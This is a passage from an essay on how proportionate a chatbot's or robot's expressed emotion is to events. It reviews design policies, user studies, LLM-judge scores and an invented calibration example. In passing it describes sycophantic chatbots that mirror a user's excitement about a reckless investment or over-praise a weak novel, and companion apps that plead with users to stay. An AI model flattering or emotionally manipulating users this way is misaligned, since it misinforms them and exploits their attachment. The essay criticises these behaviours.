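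| Benefit | Does it help the listener? | Answering a panicking user with equal alarm |

The appropriate kind, strength, object and duration of an expressed emotion depend mainly on the event, so these criteria apply to a machine's words much as they do to a person's. We can judge whether a reply expresses the emotion the event merits without deciding whether the machine feels it.

A message often contains two possible objects of emotion, so it is easy to respond to the wrong one. Someone sobbing over a cracked phone has suffered a small loss but is in great distress, and the distress merits more sorrow than the phone. "I'm sorry tonight has been so hard" responds to the distress without treating the phone as a tragedy. A system that copies the user's level of emotion can't make this distinction. Copying also leads to sycophancy, because a user who is thrilled about a reckless investment will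 get a thrilled reply.

Of the criteria, truthfulness conflicts with comfort most often. "My heart sank when I read this" is the right kind and strength of response to a sudden death, but a chatbot that says it is describing a bodily reaction it can't have. Conventional phrases are less of a problem, since people say "I'm sorry for your loss" even to near strangers, and listeners don't take it as a precise report of a feeling. A chatbot can often avoid the conflict by describing the event rather than itself. For example, "Losing him so suddenly is terrible" conveys how serious the death is without describing the speaker.

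A plain acknowledgement of the loss may still comfort the user, but probably less than a claim to share the feeling would. Rubin and colleagues' label experiments suggest that part of the comfort comes from believing that somebody shares the feeling.

The criteria of benefit and strength can also conflict. If a user reports crushing chest pain, alarm fits the danger, but calm instructions are more likely to help. Emergency call handlers stay calm for the same reason, and callers don't mistake their calm for indifference. An expression weaker than the event merits can therefore be right for the role, as long as the words still make the urgency clear.

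Exaggerating emotion is harder to justify than restraining it. A chatbot that raves about a weak novel may make the novelist happy for an evening, but it also misinforms them about the book's quality. Restraint usually misleads less, because a calm speaker can still state accurately how serious something is. A reasonable rule would let a chatbot show less emotion because of its role or the user's welfare, but not exaggerate an event's importance or invent a feeling for those reasons. The rule has exceptions, such as when a novelist asks for wild applause as a joke and both sides know that it means nothing.

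### Matching users' reactions to what the AI is

In *The Emotional Alignment Design Policy*, the philosophers Schwitzgebel and Sebo (2025) propose that designers make AI systems elicit emotional reactions that suit the systems' actual capacities and moral status. Something has moral status if it matters for its own sake, as a cat does.

Under this policy, a design can fail by making users care too much (overshooting) or too little (undershooting). Schwitzgebel and Sebo's example of overshooting is a parent who feels drawn to spend money on luxury features for a chatbot companion instead of a child's emergency dental care. For undershooting, they imagine a system with a human's full range of feelings inside a bland box. It yearns to live, but when someone is about to delete it, it can display only "Deleting the program will cancel all ongoing tasks. Continue? Y/N."

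A design can also elicit the wrong kind of reaction. Schwitzgebel and Sebo describe a sentient digital assistant that wants rest and recreation, but whose maker designed it to express satisfaction with a 168-hour working week. Its users would care about it but misunderstand what it needed.

The policy has the advantage of applying whether or not AI systems ever become sentient. If none of them has significant moral status, designers should not make them elicit reactions that only a being with such status merits. This gives a clear reason to object to a companion app that pleads "I need you!" when a user says goodbye. The same objection may apply to the chatbot that sounded sad about its dusty hardware in Li and colleagues' experiment, because if it felt nothing, the extra sympathy it drew from participants was overshooting.

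The policy allows some attachment to things without feelings. Schwitzgebel and Sebo accept that people cry at films and mourn characters in video games, and they think mourning an AI companion in the same spirit can be healthy. They object when the emotion extends beyond the fiction and affects what people do afterwards.

The main difficulty is that designers need to know an AI's capacities, and experts disagree about them. If experts think that a system either suffers greatly or feels nothing, a compromise design that elicits moderate concern would be wrong in both cases, although it might be a sensible hedge. Schwitzgebel and Sebo also ask how designers can respect users' autonomy, since some adults will want an affectionate companion and fully understand what it is. People also react differently to the same design, as De Freitas and colleagues' participants did to clinging chatbots, so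 no single wording will produce the right reaction in everyone.

The policy also leaves out much of what makes an expression disproportionate, because it only concerns how users feel about the AI. A chatbot that calls every sandwich "a masterpiece" distorts users' judgment of their own cooking, and it could do this without making anyone think that it has feelings.

### Judging the performance

*Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) proposes a broader standard called expressive alignment, which is how well an AI's communication fits the emotional, cognitive and relational needs of the people it deals with, while remaining truthful, non-manipulative and clear about its role. The standard doesn't require the AI to feel what it expresses.

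They compare an AI's emotional expressions to an actor's performance. An audience can be moved by an actor's grief without asking whether the actor feels it, and can judge whether the performance suits the scene. By this comparison, people can evaluate an AI's expressions before anyone knows whether machines are conscious.

Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin also explain where the comparison between chatbots and actors fails. A theatre audience knows it is watching a performance, but a child or a lonely or grieving person talking to a chatbot may not. An actor also gives much the same performance for everyone, while a chatbot can remember a person's vulnerabilities and adapt to them. They therefore add a test of "boundary integrity", which covers whether a system encourages dependence, simulates intimacy where it doesn't belong, or heightens users' emotions to keep them engaged.

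Knowing that an emotion is simulated may not be enough to prevent attachment. In a study of 51 people by Huang, Xu and Hong (2026), *How Would You Like Your AI to Respond?*, 46 recognised that an AI's emotions are simulated. Yet 38 thought they could form an emotional connection with a chatbot, rising to 44 after they read a series of its replies. Thinking a connection is possible is not the same as becoming attached, but these answers suggest that a notice reading "this is a performance" would not be enough to prevent attachment.

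Expressive alignment covers most of the criteria in the table above, but its breadth is also a weakness. The definition includes both the user's needs and truthfulness but doesn't rank them for cases where a false claim of shared feeling would comfort someone. Two evaluators could therefore apply it carefully and score the same reply very differently. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin warn that a test of expressive alignment "should not simply reward sentimental tone", but they offer a framework rather than a finished test and report no data on how well people can apply it.

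### What existing measures reward

The simplest way to measure appropriateness is to ask people which reply they prefer. Huang and colleagues gave participants twelve situations, such as a promotion, a breakup and a death. For each situation, language models had written an unemotional reply, a moderately emotional one and a deeply emotional one. The researchers kept the replies as similar as they could in length and amount of advice.

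Afterwards, participants rated their satisfaction with the moderate style at 7.98 on average, the deep style at 7.96 and the unemotional style at 4.96. Ratings of the deep style varied more than those of the moderate style (standard deviations of 2.18 and 1.32). All six participants who had initially favoured unemotional replies moved towards more emotional ones, but nine of the 19 who had favoured deep emotion moved to moderate, often because the deep replies seemed exaggerated or artificial.

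Huang and colleagues conclude that preferences depend strongly on the situation, but their test statistics suggest a weaker effect. The situation explained only about 5% of the variation left after accounting for differences between people, and no two situations differed reliably.

Participants more often chose deep emotion for a move to a new apartment, while the end of a three-year relationship drew relatively more moderate and unemotional choices, though few people would say the apartment matters more. If the pattern is real, the strength of emotion people want depends on more than the event's importance. They may want a chatbot to amplify their joy but help them calm down after a loss. A system that scored well on this measure would give people the tone they like, which is closer to the criterion of benefit than to fittingness.

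Another approach is to ask whether an expression suits the situation. *Evaluating human perceptions of android robot facial expressions* (Fujii, Ishi and colleagues, 2025) describes 63 facial expressions created for Nikola, a child-like robot. They include complex emotions, physical states such as hunger, and different intensities. In an online survey of 121 people, on average 82.5% of those who saw a photograph of an expression judged it appropriate. But only four to seven people rated each expression, so one person could change its score by 14 to 25 percentage points. A still photograph also can't show whether an expression comes too late or lasts too long.

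Fujii and colleagues then took Nikola to Expo 2025 in Osaka, where more than 600 visitors described situations for it to react to. GPT-4o picked three suitable emotions from a list of 127 labels, and Nikola showed one of them. If the visitor didn't like that expression, Nikola showed another. Visitors later rated how appropriately it had responded.

Visitors who described only a situation gave higher ratings than those who named an emotion or a physical state, even though a robot that looks sad when asked to look sad has done what it should. Fujii and colleagues suggest that people see more agency in a robot that has to infer the emotion. If so, the ratings partly measure how impressed people were by that inference, not just whether the robot's face suited the situation. But the visitors chose their own wording, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Because Nikola could try again,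 the ratings may also reflect how well it recovered from a bad first guess.

Language models can also act as judges, which is cheaper. *Sentipolis* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulated a small town of 25 characters, all played by language models, and gave each an emotional state that changed with events. Three other language models scored the characters' behaviour. One score, from 0 to 10, was for emotional appropriateness, which the researchers defined as expressed emotion that matches the context and intensity. Separate scores covered emotional continuity, empathy and believability.

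The three AI judges ranked the systems similarly on appropriateness, with an average rank correlation of 0.88, but they used the scale differently. When GPT-4o-mini played the characters, one judge rated its appropriateness 5.1, another 6.7 and the third 7.1, so a score of 7 means little unless we know which judge gave it. Human raters agreed with one another fairly well on appropriateness (0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) and somewhat less well with one of the AI judges (0.63).

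Other results raise doubts about whether the appropriateness score captures intensity. Giving GPT-4o-mini's characters an emotional state made them less believable according to all three judges, and Fu and colleagues think the model was overexpressing emotions. Yet two of the judges gave the model a higher appropriateness score. If the characters were exaggerated, these two judges either missed it or let a better choice of emotion outweigh it.

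The simulation also shows how hard it is to specify the right duration. Fu and colleagues made every emotion fade by half every two hours:

emotion after t hours = starting emotion × 2^(−t/2)

After the simulation's twelve hours, 1/64 of the original emotion would remain unless something renewed it. That rate seems about right for irritation at a rude customer but much too fast for grief. When the researchers turned the fading off in a test with one model and one judge, appropriateness rose by 1.6 points and believability fell by 1.2. Since the appropriateness score rose when emotions never faded, it is not a reliable guide to whether an emotion lasts the right length of time.

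Believability is also the wrong goal for many chatbots. Fu and colleagues regard minor breaches of social norms as a sign of realism, which makes sense for a simulated shopkeeper who dislikes a local politician. Users would not want an assistant that snapped at them because its previous conversation had gone badly, even though that would be believable in the same way.

### A worked example

None of these measures directly tests whether a system's expressed emotion grows with the importance of the event. A simple way to test this would be to send a chatbot messages about increasingly important events and score the intensity of its replies. The numbers in the following illustration are invented. "Warranted intensity" is how much enthusiasm raters think the news merits, from 0 to 10, before they see any reply.

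| User's message | Warranted intensity | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I finally tidied my desk" | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| "I passed my driving test" | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| "I got the job I trained four years for" | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| "My daughter's scan shows the cancer has gone" | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| Average | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Both systems have the right average, so a company that checked only the average would conclude that neither was too enthusiastic. But System B responds as enthusiastically to the desk as to the scan. Its replies are too strong for the first message and too weak for the last, and the errors cancel out.

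A line fitted through each system's scores reveals the difference:

- System A: expressed intensity = 1.2 + 0.76 × warranted intensity
- System B: expressed intensity = 5 + 0 × warranted intensity

A perfectly proportionate system would have an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. System A's slope of 0.76 means that it shows slightly too much enthusiasm for small events and slightly too little for large ones. System B's slope of 0 means that it shows the same enthusiasm for every event, which is as uninformative as praise from someone who praises everybody. The average absolute error is 0.5 points for System A and 2.5 for System B.

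Correlation alone is not a good test either. A third system that scored 7, 8, 9 and 10 on these messages would have a correlation of 0.997 with the warranted scores, because its enthusiasm always rises with the importance of the news. But its scores would be 3.5 points too high on average, and it would express more enthusiasm about a tidy desk than System A does about a new job.

The warranted scores are the hardest part to get right. When Vennemeyer and colleagues asked people to identify excessive praise, teachers and researchers agreed only moderately, and there is no reason to expect raters to agree more about joy. Mason suggests that a range of strengths can be proportional, which partly solves this problem. If any score within one point of the warranted score counts as proportionate, System A is proportionate on all four messages and System B on two.

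A fuller test would include bad news, since a system might respond proportionately only to good news. It would also describe each event twice, once flatly and once with exclamation marks. If a system's replies were much more excited in the second version, it would be responding to the user's punctuation. Such a system could look well calibrated only because people usually sound more excited about more important events.
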